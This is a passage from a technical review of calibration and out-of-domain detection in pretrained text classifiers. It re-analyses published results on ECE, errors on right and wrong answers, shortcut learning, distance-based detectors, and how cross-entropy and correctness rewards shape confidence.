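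Adding the textures improved out-of-domain calibration for both fine-tuned classifiers and those trained from scratch, including on medical images, which look nothing like the textures. However, it sometimes worsened calibration on images from the original source, much as label smoothing does. For ensembles, adding the textures often worsened out-of-domain calibration too, and fitting an ordinary temperature to each member before averaging worked better.

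## Better calibration or higher accuracy

Most of the pretrained classifiers in these studies were both more accurate and better calibrated than those trained from scratch, so part of the improvement in calibration may come from their higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that pretrained language models do not learn to become calibrated during training, and that pretraining raises confidence in both right and wrong answers.

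### The same network with and without pretraining

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained RoBERTa and T5 and also trained both architectures from random weights, the control that Desai and Durrett's comparison lacked. They added an LSTM and two simple models that use only word counts. The tasks were SST-2 (film reviews), MNLI (inference), AG News (news on four topics) and Yahoo (questions on ten topics).

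In their fine-tuning, a template such as "It was ___" preceded each review, the network filled the blank, and the probabilities of "good" and "bad" served as label probabilities. This added no new output layer, so the pretrained versions began with an output layer that had already learned to predict words.

Besides ECE, the paper reports two errors meant to capture what goes wrong for a user. Someone may reject a right answer because its confidence is low, or accept a wrong one because its confidence is high:

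- The error on right answers is 1 minus the average confidence on right answers.
- The error on wrong answers is the average confidence on wrong answers.

Pretraining lowered ECE on SST-2 and AG News and made a negligible difference on MNLI and Yahoo. It consistently raised the calibration error on wrong answers. Chen and colleagues say this partly contradicts Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika's finding that pretraining improves calibration.

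The contradiction in ECE is mild, since pretraining improved it on two datasets and barely changed it on the other two. The comparison also used only in-domain test data, whereas Desai and Durrett found their largest improvements mostly out-of-domain. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the error on wrong answers, and whether that error measures calibration at all.

### Under-fitted and over-fitted states

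The paper treats pretraining as one of six factors that affect how closely a network fits its training data. The others are dataset difficulty, the number of training examples, the number of training steps, the number of trainable weights, and network size. Varying these factors produced two patterns.

In the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise as the network fits the data better, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. In the over-fitted state, accuracy has levelled off but confidence keeps rising, so ECE grows. Confidence in wrong answers rises in both states.

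Larger versions of T5 had lower ECE on SST-2 and MNLI, where they were also clearly more accurate. On Yahoo, accuracy stopped improving as the model got larger, and ECE rose. Chen and colleagues think earlier studies missed this increase because they used tasks on which accuracy was still improving.

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) found that, in ordinary settings, an image classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) on test data is no larger than the gap between its training and test accuracy. A transformer trained on CIFAR-10 was well calibrated until that gap opened, and then became overconfident. This empirical pattern has known exceptions, but it suggests that pretraining could improve calibration by narrowing the gap, which leaves less room for overconfidence.

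### How accuracy changes calibration error

The two errors determine overconfidence exactly. Write a for accuracy, r for the error on right answers and w for the error on wrong ones. Average confidence is a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w, and subtracting a gives

$$\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)\,w - a\,r$$

The error on wrong answers counts only in proportion to how many answers are wrong. This matters for T5 fine-tuned on MNLI, which Chen and colleagues tested on MNLI and on two harder inference sets. HANS contains sentence pairs on which common rules of thumb fail, such as assuming that one sentence follows from the other because they share words. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool existing models.

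| Test set | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE | Error on right answers | Error on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.50 | 94.85 | 8.35 | 3.47 | 84.12 |
| HANS | 55.06 | 92.36 | 37.30 | 5.96 | 90.30 |
| ANLI | 31.31 | 85.58 | 54.27 | 16.22 | 86.41 |

On MNLI the formula gives 0.135 × 84.1 − 0.865 × 3.5, or about 8.4 points, which matches the ECE. If the 84.1 and 3.5 had stayed the same and only accuracy had changed, overconfidence would have been 35.9 points on HANS and 56.7 on ANLI, close to the actual 37.3 and 54.3. Nearly all of the increase in ECE therefore comes from the fall in accuracy. T5's confidence in its wrong answers was about the same on MNLI and ANLI, but its error rate was five times as high on ANLI.

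Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, showed the same effect with a single BERT-based system that answers questions from Wikipedia. They resampled its predictions so that 10%, 50% or 90% of them were right. The ECE was 70.0, 34.2 and 8.0 points respectively. MacroCE, their average of the calibration errors on right and wrong answers, stayed between 44.3 and 45.3.

Higher accuracy can also make calibration look better on unfamiliar data. RoBERTa fine-tuned on DynaSent, a deliberately difficult sentiment dataset, had an ECE of 17.1 points in-domain and 12.5 on Amazon food reviews. Its average confidence rose from 94.6% in-domain to 97.8% on the reviews, but its accuracy rose more, from 78.6% to 85.5%.

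### A bound on average confidence

Desai and Durrett did not report average confidence in their main results, but their accuracy and ECE figures put limits on it. Gaps in opposite directions add up in ECE but cancel in the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big| \;\ge\; \Big|\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big)\Big| = \big|\text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence}\big|$$

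Average confidence must therefore lie within one ECE of accuracy, in either direction. This holds for any choice of bins, and for averages over several training runs. For the classifiers that Desai and Durrett trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, it gives these limits:

| Classifier | Accuracy on MNLI (%) | Lowest possible average confidence (%) | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
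| DA | 57.1 | 48.3 | 65.9 |
| ESIM | 60.9 | 48.1 | 73.7 |
| BERT | 73.5 | 66.5 | 80.6 |
| RoBERTa | 78.8 | 75.2 | 82.4 |

RoBERTa was more confident than ESIM, with an average confidence of at least 75.2% compared with at most 73.7%. It was better calibrated because it was 17.9 points more accurate. If both were overconfident in every bin, which is likely on unfamiliar text, RoBERTa was about 9 points more confident than ESIM, half the difference in accuracy. The ranges for BERT and ESIM overlap, so it is unclear from these figures which of those two was more confident.

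The claim that pretraining made calibration error up to 3.5 times lower comes from this comparison, and here Chen and colleagues are largely right. Pretraining made the classifier both more confident and more accurate on unfamiliar text.

On HellaSWAG, however, higher accuracy cannot account for BERT's better calibration. BERT was only 2 points more accurate than DA (34.5% against 32.5%), yet its ECE was 28 points lower. BERT's average confidence was at most 47.1% and DA's was probably near 73%, so the pretrained classifier does seem to have been less overconfident. BERT's ECE differed by 10 points between the two halves of the dataset, which makes HellaSWAG a weak basis for a general claim, but the difference between BERT and DA is much larger.

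Higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration in current language models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and found that accuracy and calibration tended to improve together, but the correlation was "far from perfect".

### Confidence in wrong answers

A perfectly calibrated classifier can be highly confident in its wrong answers. A classifier that gives every prediction 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it is 95% confident in every mistake. Its error on wrong answers is 95, worse than T5's on MNLI.

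A calibrated classifier has no overall gap, so the two errors in the overconfidence formula must satisfy (1 − a)w = a × r. In the example, 0.05 × 95 and 0.95 × 5 are both 4.75. A calibrated classifier can therefore have a very large error on wrong answers, as long as wrong answers are rare. A second classifier that gives every prediction 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is equally well calibrated. Its error on wrong answers is lower, but only because it is less accurate.

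The error on wrong answers is also hard to compare between two classifiers because they make different mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets ten examples wrong, five with 60% confidence and five with 90%, for an average confidence of 75%. If a better classifier corrects the five less confident mistakes and changes nothing else, its average confidence on the remaining mistakes is 90%. Its error on wrong answers is 15 points higher, although it is no more confident about any example it still gets wrong. Pretraining could raise the error in this way, and the averages that Chen and colleagues report cannot rule that out.

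A classifier's ordinary confidence can't get near zero error either. With two labels, the top label always has a probability of at least 50%, so the error on wrong answers is at least 50 points, however good the classifier is.

Averaging the two errors does not produce a measure of calibration. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30, so overstating confidence improves the score. MacroCE weights right and wrong answers equally, which changes the threshold but still rewards extreme confidence. A system gets the best score by giving 100% to every answer more likely to be right than its average and 0% to all the others. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some uses call for intermediate confidence, which their measure discourages.

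### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The two errors reflect whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) treats this as a separate task, called failure prediction, and measures it with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 examples and get 800 right. The first gives every example 80% confidence. The second gives 600 examples 95% confidence and gets 570 of them right. It gives the other 400 examples 57.5% confidence and gets 230 of them right.

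| | Always 80% | 95% or 57.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 80 | 80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Error on right answers | 20 | 16 |
| Error on wrong answers | 80 | 63 |
| AUROC (%) | 50 | 78 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.126 |

Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a hospital decide which 600 cases to automate and which 400 to send to a doctor. The automated cases would include 30 mistakes with the second classifier, but the hospital would expect 120 with the first because it would have to choose the cases at random.

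The Brier score rewards both properties. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain why. The Brier score and cross-entropy both split into two parts, calibration error and refinement error. If P is the confidence and C is the actual accuracy of predictions made with that confidence, the split for the Brier score is

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(P - C)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[C(1 - C)\big]$$

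The first term is calibration error, which is zero for both classifiers in the table. The second is refinement error, the loss that would remain after correcting the confidence values as well as possible. It is lowest when C is close to 0 or 1, meaning the confidence is a strong indicator of whether an answer is right.

Rescaling a classifier's predictions after training, for example with a temperature, can correct calibration, but it cannot improve their ranking if it keeps them in the same order. *Beyond ECE* (2026) points out that because such rescaling leaves ranking measures unchanged, those measures carry no information about calibration.

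This suggests a fairer test of pretraining. Berta and colleagues estimate refinement error as the loss after temperature scaling. Measuring it for a pretrained network and for the same network trained from scratch would show how much of the difference in loss a single temperature could have removed. Neither Desai and Durrett nor Chen and colleagues made that comparison. The test would need a carefully chosen stopping point, because calibration error and refinement error reach their minimums at different times during training. In a network that Berta and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, neither error was at its minimum in the epoch with the lowest total loss.

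T5's confidence did not reliably rank right answers above wrong ones, a failure that ECE does not measure. On MNLI, its average confidence was 96.5% on right answers and 84.1% on wrong ones. The gap was smaller on HANS, at 94.0% and 90.3%, and reversed on ANLI, at 83.8% and 86.4%. Temperature scaling lowered both ANLI figures, but confidence was still higher on wrong answers (76.6%) than on right ones (73.1%).

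Chen and colleagues had more success in-domain with a second T5, trained to classify the first one's predictions as right or wrong. On Amazon reviews this separated right answers from wrong ones much better, cutting average confidence in wrong answers from 82.1% to 3.4%, while confidence in right answers fell from 97.0% to 77.0%. But ECE rose from 4.9 to 20.7 points because the new confidence values were far too low overall. This is probably because the second model learned from equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, whereas the first model was right 91% of the time. Rescaling might fix the problem. On ANLI, however, a second model trained on MNLI predictions was still more confident in wrong answers (45.1%) than in right ones (34.2%).

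Si and colleagues found that a useless method can easily win on ECE. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on held-out questions, produced an ECE of 2.0 points, against 4.7 for temperature scaling. They then asked 20 people to judge whether the system's answers to 100 questions were right. The judgements had an F1 score (which combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers accepted) of 0.46 when people saw no confidence values, 0.48 with the system's uncorrected values and 0.54 with temperature-scaled ones. The score was 0.58 when the confidence was either 1 or 0, depending on whether copies of the system saved during training agreed on the answer. Temperature scaling improved people's judgements and cut ECE from 30.4 points to 4.7, but the method that led to the best judgements had the highest ECE, 33.1. With only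 five people per condition, the gap between 0.54 and 0.58 may be due to chance.

### Ten bins or a hundred

The two sides also measured ECE differently. Desai and Durrett used 10 bins of equal width, while Chen and colleagues, following Minderer and colleagues, used 100 bins of equal mass (equal numbers of predictions).

Using more bins reduces cancellation but adds noise, which can be large on a small test set. The SST-2 test set has 872 reviews, so 100 equal-size bins would hold about nine each. A classifier that gave every review 95% confidence and had a 95% chance of being right on each would be perfectly calibrated, but its measured ECE would average about 6 points. With 10 equal-width bins, it would average about 0.6. On MNLI, which has 9,815 pairs, a perfectly calibrated classifier that gave every pair 86.5% confidence would average 2.8 points with 100 bins. T5's ECE on MNLI was 2.75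 after temperature scaling, so there may have been little real error left. Chance adds less to ECE when confidence varies between predictions, but small differences in ECE on SST-2 still should not count for much.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) showed, in simulations with a known true error, that equal-mass bins are more accurate than equal-width ones and that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set. So equal mass was the better choice, but 100 bins were too many for SST-2. Si and colleagues compared the two kinds of bin in 16 cases and never found a difference above half a point.

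Binning cannot explain why the two studies disagree. On each of the three inference sets, T5's ECE (8.35, 37.30 and 54.27) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and no choice of bins can give a lower ECE. This bound also shows that the paper contains some errors. RoBERTa's average confidence on MNLI is 10.34 points above its accuracy, but its reported ECE is 9.50, which is impossible if all three figures come from the same predictions. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.

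### Calibration and shortcuts

Another objection is that a low ECE may reflect a model's reliance on shortcuts, superficial cues such as single words or punctuation marks that happen to work. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five pretrained networks, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text datasets and looked for such shortcuts.

The method first estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction and keeps the top three. If these words are among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset, the prediction counts as a shortcut. In one example, a classifier filed a news story about American relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" under business instead of world news.

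Bihani and Rayz conclude that the networks with lower ECE tended to rely more on shortcuts, but their figures support this only in part. Networks with a higher share of shortcut predictions tended to have a lower ECE on three datasets and a higher ECE on four, while on AG News all five networks had the same ECE. BERT used the most shortcuts on both CoLA, a test of grammaticality, and TREC, a set of questions to sort by type. It had the lowest ECE on CoLA but the highest on TREC, at 39 points against 2 to 11 for the others.

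The paper bases its conclusion on a ratio, the F1 score divided by the share of shortcut predictions, and treats a low ratio as a sign of reliance on shortcuts. But the ratio is also low when a classifier is bad at the task. On a dataset of ironic tweets, BERT used shortcuts less than any other network and still had the second-lowest ratio, because its F1 score was about 39 out of 100.

Some of the ECE figures are also hard to believe. On SST-2 they are between 44 and 47 points for networks with F1 scores of 90 to 95. With two labels, confidence cannot fall below 50%, so these networks would have had to be close to 50% confident on nearly every review. RoBERTa had an ECE of 5.5 points on SST-2 in Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal's study. The shortcut test is also broad, since it counts "awesome" in a positive review as a shortcut, which most people would call evidence.

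A classifier can be well calibrated on its test set while relying on shortcuts. On AG News, every network had an ECE of about 1 point, although shortcuts accounted for 92% to 97% of predictions. If a cue works as often in the test data as it did in training, it produces accurate and well-calibrated predictions there, but ECE on that data cannot show what will happen where the cue fails. Temperature scaling lowered T5's ECE on MNLI to 2.75 points, but the same rescaled classifier had an ECE of 28.9 points on HANS, which tests cases where such cues fail.

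## Recognising inputs from outside the training domain

A classifier of film reviews that receives a post about motorcycles still has to output "positive" or "negative". Neither answer is right, so no confidence level is correct in the ordinary sense. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) propose that the ideal output here gives every label equal probability, which means 50% confidence with two labels and 5% with twenty.

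Out-of-distribution detection only requires a classifier to give foreign inputs lower confidence than ordinary ones. Kong and colleagues describe two classifiers that both give two ordinary inputs 90% and 95% confidence. One gives two foreign inputs 80% and 85%, and the other gives them 10% and 15%. Both have an AUROC of 100%, because every foreign input scores below every ordinary one. Kong and colleagues regard the first as badly calibrated, since only a threshold between 85% and 90% separates the two groups. The narrow range is less of a problem than it sounds, because one can set the threshold from ordinary inputs alone, for example at the confidence that 95% of them exceed. The high confidence on foreign inputs matters more to someone who reads "80%" as the chance that the prediction is right.

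### Confidence as the detector

The standard baseline flags inputs with low confidence. Its anomaly score is the highest label probability (the maximum softmax probability) with the sign reversed:

$$s(x) = -\max_k \, p_k(x)$$

Besides AUROC, researchers report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FAR95. Suppose a classifier sees 100 ordinary reviews and 20 foreign texts, and its confidence is below 90% on 19 of the foreign texts. Flagging everything below 90% then catches 95% of the foreign texts. If 12 of the ordinary reviews also fall below 90%, the FAR95 is 12%. Random guessing gives an FAR95 of 95%, because it has to flag 95% of everything to catch 95% of the foreign texts.

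Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared pretrained transformers with older text models. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, only counts words. The others either averaged word2vec or GloVe word vectors or passed them to an LSTM or a convolutional network, which scans short runs of words.

"Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness" first measures how well models performed on text from new sources, using seven datasets that cover reviews, sentence similarity, reading comprehension and inference. The models differed most on sentence similarity. When an LSTM trained on image captions was tested on video captions, the correlation between its scores and the correct ones fell from 0.76 to 0.38, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.94. They differed little on film reviews, where moving from critics' short reviews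 to amateurs' long ones lowered BERT-base's accuracy by 4.4 points and the ConvNets' by 3.8 to 4.4.

In the detection experiments, classifiers were trained on SST-2 film reviews and then shown text from five other sources: newsgroup posts, picture captions, two sets of sentence pairs, and sentences from a translation dataset. The table gives averages over the five sources.

| Classifier | FAR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
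|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 85.4 | 60.4 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT-base | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT-large | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.0 | 88.7 |

The pretrained classifiers were clearly better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, and some of the older classifiers were no better than chance. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17%, so it was usually more confident about a post than about a film review. Newsgroup posts are long, and a model that adds up a contribution from every word may produce larger scores for longer texts.

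Higher accuracy explains less of the improvement in detection than of the improvement in ECE. The LSTM with word2vec was more accurate on SST-2 than the ConvNet with GloVe (87.5% against 84.8%) but much worse at detection. RoBERTa was 3.7 points more accurate than BERT-base but raised more false alarms. The amount of pretraining text does not fully explain the results either, because GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied text and the pretraining task may both help. As in Desai and Durrett's comparison, though, the older classifiers also had a different design.

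Model size made little difference. BERT-large was barely better at detection than BERT-base, and larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not lose less accuracy on new sources than smaller ones. Distilling BERT into a smaller network did some harm. The resulting model, DistilBERT, had a FAR95 9.5 points higher than BERT-base's, and in reading comprehension it lost 10.2 points when moved from CNN to Daily Mail articles, while BERT-base lost 6.6.

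Even the good detectors were far from reliable. To catch 95% of the translation sentences, RoBERTa would have wrongly flagged 65% of the film reviews. All five sources of out-of-domain text also differ plainly from film reviews. In the 2019 image experiments, pretraining hardly helped when the images from outside the training domain were ordinary photographs.

### Distance from the training data

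A sentiment classifier reduces hundreds of numbers that represent a text to two scores, and a detector based on confidence ignores everything the scores leave out. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, used the representation itself. They measured how far a text lies from the nearest class of training examples:

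$$d(x) = \min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here h(x) is the representation of text x, μ_c is the average representation of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much examples vary around their class averages in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to departures from the class average in directions where the training examples vary little. Suppose a class is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. A text at (2, 0) has a distance of (2/2)² = 1. A text at (0, 1) has a distance of (1/0.1)² = 100, although it is closer to the centre in a straight line.

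Podolskiy and colleagues tested this on three datasets of requests to digital assistants, which a classifier sorts by intent. CLINC150 has 150 intents plus requests that fit none of them. The out-of-domain inputs in ROSTD are mostly vague or emotional remarks. For SNIPS, which has seven intents, they left some out of training and treated those as out-of-domain. The table gives FAR95.

| Classifier and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
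|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, confidence | 31.2 | 63.0 | 49.9 |
| ConvNet, confidence | 26.4 | 22.2 | 24.4 |
| ConvNet, distance | 16.4 | 7.6 | 49.3 |
| RoBERTa, confidence | 11.6 | 2.2 | 25.5 |
| RoBERTa, distance | 6.8 | 0.5 | 12.3 |

With RoBERTa, distance detected out-of-domain inputs better than confidence did on all three datasets, though the SNIPS figures vary widely with the choice of held-out intents. With the ConvNet, distance was much worse than confidence on SNIPS, so the method depends on a good representation. Distillation degraded distance-based detection less than confidence-based detection.

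Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the result to how fine-tuning arranges the representations. Fine-tuned RoBERTa gathers the requests for each intent into a tight cluster, and the cluster centres lie at nearly right angles to one another. With 150 intents, ordinary requests therefore vary mainly along about 150 directions and hardly at all along the others. A request from outside the training domain usually deviates a little along those other directions, and dividing by their tiny variance makes the deviation large. Podolskiy and colleagues did not find this pattern in RoBERTa without fine-tuning, and they conclude that fine-tuning on the task plays a crucial role.

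The detector failed on requests close in meaning to a known intent. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message".

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They computed the same distance with RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. Their error rate swaps the roles of in-domain and out-of-domain texts in FAR95. It is the share of out-of-domain texts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-domain ones.

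| Ordinary texts | Foreign texts | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, not fine-tuned | Missed, fine-tuned (%) | Missed, not fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | RTE sentence pairs | 94.5 | 100.0 | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 96.1 | 99.0 | 20.6 | 1.2 |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 89.3 | 99.6 | 61.8 | 0.4 |
| News, some topics | News, other topics | 87.7 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 93.9 |

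Without fine-tuning, detection of texts from outside the training domain was nearly perfect whenever they came from a different source than the training texts, but close to chance when both were news stories and only the topics differed. Using the distance to the nearest training example instead raised the AUROC on news from 55.0% to 81.6%, still well below the fine-tuned network's 92.5%.

Plots of the representations suggest why. The pretrained network puts each source of text in its own cluster, with topics or labels mixed together. Fine-tuning splits the training source's cluster into one cluster per label, and foreign texts end up between them. This would also help explain why RoBERTa fine-tuned on Quora questions was nearly certain about Wikipedia text. When the foreign texts come from the same source as the training texts, both start in one cluster and fine-tuning separates them. Podolskiy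 and colleagues used foreign requests that mostly resembled ordinary ones, so the two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions.

Longer fine-tuning made distance-based detection of foreign sources worse. On IMDB, accuracy was 93.8% after one epoch and 93.9% after ten, but the share of SST-2 reviews that went undetected rose from 25% to 62%. Stopping early would have avoided that rise with almost no loss of accuracy. The loss would have been larger on newsgroup posts, where accuracy rose from 79% to 86% over the same period. Training only a new output layer leaves the pretrained representation unchanged, but it reached just 61% accuracy on the newsgroups after 100 epochs. Where running two networks is practical, the pretrained one could detect foreign text and the fine-tuned one could classify the rest.

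The IMDB result also shows a problem with rejecting inputs because they come from a new source. SST-2 contains film reviews with the same two labels, so a classifier trained on IMDB can label them. In the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, BERT-base trained on IMDB classified 87.6% of SST-2 reviews correctly. A detector that rejected nearly all of them would discard mostly correct answers. Near-perfect detection of a new source is therefore useful only if the classifier cannot handle that source.

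### Training for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to change fine-tuning so that the classifier's own confidence becomes a better signal. Kong and colleagues began with a case where BERT was poorly calibrated even in-domain. On posts from 15 newsgroups, BERT was more accurate than a small ConvNet (87.4% against 83.9%) but had a higher ECE (9.5 points against 4.0). They attribute this to BERT's large capacity and the shortage of labelled data (about 7,000 posts), but training for up to ten epochs probably contributed too.

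Their method adds two kinds of artificial example during fine-tuning. The word "manifold" here means the region of the input space that real texts occupy. BERT turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) before processing it, and the method changes those numbers directly:

- For an on-manifold example x′, it shifts the embedding very slightly so that the network's features move towards those of another training text. The target y′ gives 90% of the probability to the original label and 10% to the other text's label.
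- For an off-manifold example x″, it takes a step ten times as large, in a direction that raises the loss, and rewards the network for being uncertain about the result.

The full loss for a text x with label y is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q(y \mid x) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(y' \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x')\big) - H\big(q(\cdot \mid x'')\big)$$

where q is the classifier's probability distribution over labels and H is entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely.

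The paper scores detection by the average F1 over all confidence thresholds up to 50%, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the table, the classifier trained on all 20 newsgroups is tested on SST-2 film reviews, and the one trained on 15 is tested on posts from the other five.

| Training | ECE, 20 groups | Detecting film reviews | ECE, 15 groups | Detecting the other five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.61 | 21.65 | 9.24 | 2.66 |
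| Off-manifold examples only | 7.98 | 55.40 | 6.51 | 6.22 |
| On-manifold examples only | 6.76 | 43.87 | 4.48 | 5.33 |
| Both | 4.43 | 63.92 | 3.69 | 9.69 |

Both kinds of example helped, and the off-manifold ones did more for detecting film reviews. But the detection score depends on absolute confidence, so it would also rise if the classifier became less confident about everything. Temperature scaling alone raised it from 21.65 to 32.64. The paper gives no AUROC for these classifiers, which would have shown how much of the gain came from better separation. The unseen newsgroups remained very hard to detect. On the 15 groups, on-manifold examples with a larger step gave a lower ECE than the combination (2.77), which suggests that better handling of text from outside the training domain makes calibration within it somewhat worse.

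Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, pursue the same aim with Bayesian statistics. A prior is a probability distribution that describes which network weights are plausible before training. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights is equivalent to using a prior centred on them. Rudner and colleagues' prior also favours weights that make the network very uncertain about inputs unlike the training data. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) describes how to build such a prior from a set of "context" inputs supplied by the researcher. The prior gives high probability to weights that produce uncertain predictions on those inputs. Because exact calculation over all the weights is infeasible, Rudner and colleagues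 optimise an approximation. They report significant improvements in calibration and in detecting new classes, on both images and text.

The context inputs have to resemble the inputs the classifier will receive later. *Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation with Large Vision–Language Model Priors* (2026) objects that an earlier, related method of Rudner's needs such samples as well as pretraining data, and that medical projects rarely have them. Kong and colleagues generate their examples instead, but a slightly altered newsgroup post may be a poor substitute for a film review.

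### Detection with larger language models

Recent work increasingly leaves the large model unchanged. *ReMaD* (2026) builds both a classifier and a detector from statistics of a pretrained model's representations, with no training. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two detectors that need no labels. One measures Mahalanobis distance from a single centre for all the training data. The other trains a small diffusion model to remove noise from the representations, then uses it to judge whether a new representation is typical.

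With BERT, the diffusion detector was better on CLINC150 and the distance detector on SST. With Qwen3, both detectors improved as the model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and the difference between them almost disappeared. Frozen image models have improved too. The diffusion detector separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 94.3%, compared with about 75% for the pretrained networks of 2019.

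*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in tests, LLaMA models detected out-of-domain inputs effectively without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning on in-domain data could improve detection further. Fine-tuning them to generate text generalised better than other fine-tuning, which the survey attributes to its similarity to pretraining.

A large model can also answer that a request fits none of the labels. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of CLINC150 intents and no training examples. It caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa with an extra "out of scope" label caught 58.1%.

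The gap partly reflects how readily each model rejects a request. The paper's F1 scores imply that RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 10 of the 4,500 ordinary requests and Claude about 160. Claude was also less accurate on ordinary requests (89.2% against RoBERTa's 96.0%). In the 2021 experiments of Podolskiy and colleagues, a distance-based RoBERTa detector caught 95% of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests while flagging 6.8% of ordinary ones. Much of RoBERTa's low detection rate may therefore come from relying on an extra label instead of an adjustable threshold.

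## Fine-tuning large language models with cross-entropy and with reinforcement learning

The text classifiers in most of the earlier studies had between a few million and a few hundred million weights, and most of them got a new output layer for their task. A developer today may instead fine-tune a language model with billions of weights and read the label off the next token it produces. Developers also train such models with reinforcement learning, which the studies of BERT and RoBERTa did not use. These larger models can still have a low calibration error on the trained task after brief fine-tuning, but this depends on the training signal and on how one measures confidence. None of the studies below trained an equally large model from scratch, so they cannot show how much pretraining contributes to the result.

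### Answering with a token

For a multiple-choice task, the prompt lists the options under letters and ends with something like "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of the letter it picks serves as its confidence. Researchers often rescale the letters' probabilities so that they add up to 100%. If there are two options, A with 60% and B with 20%, A's confidence becomes 75%.

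Unlike BERT, a language model that answers with a letter already has label probabilities before fine-tuning, though they can be badly wrong. Fine-tuning can therefore improve or damage the model's calibration.

### What each training signal favours

Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the right label. In reinforcement learning on correctness, the model generates an answer, and a program checks it and assigns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

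Suppose a model often meets a kind of question where A is right 70% of the time and B is right 30% of the time, and nothing in the question shows which. If the model gives A the probability p, the averages are

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p), \qquad \text{reward} = 0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

| Probability of A | Average cross-entropy (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
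|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.580 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.660 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.696 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.700 |

When A is the correct answer to 70% of a group of similar two-choice questions, cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives A a probability of 70%, which is the calibrated value. In reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, the expected reward keeps rising until the model always answers A. That is sensible if only accuracy matters, since always picking A is right on 70% of the questions, while picking it 70% of the time is right on just 58%. But the model's confidence is then 100%, even though it is wrong on 30% of the questions.

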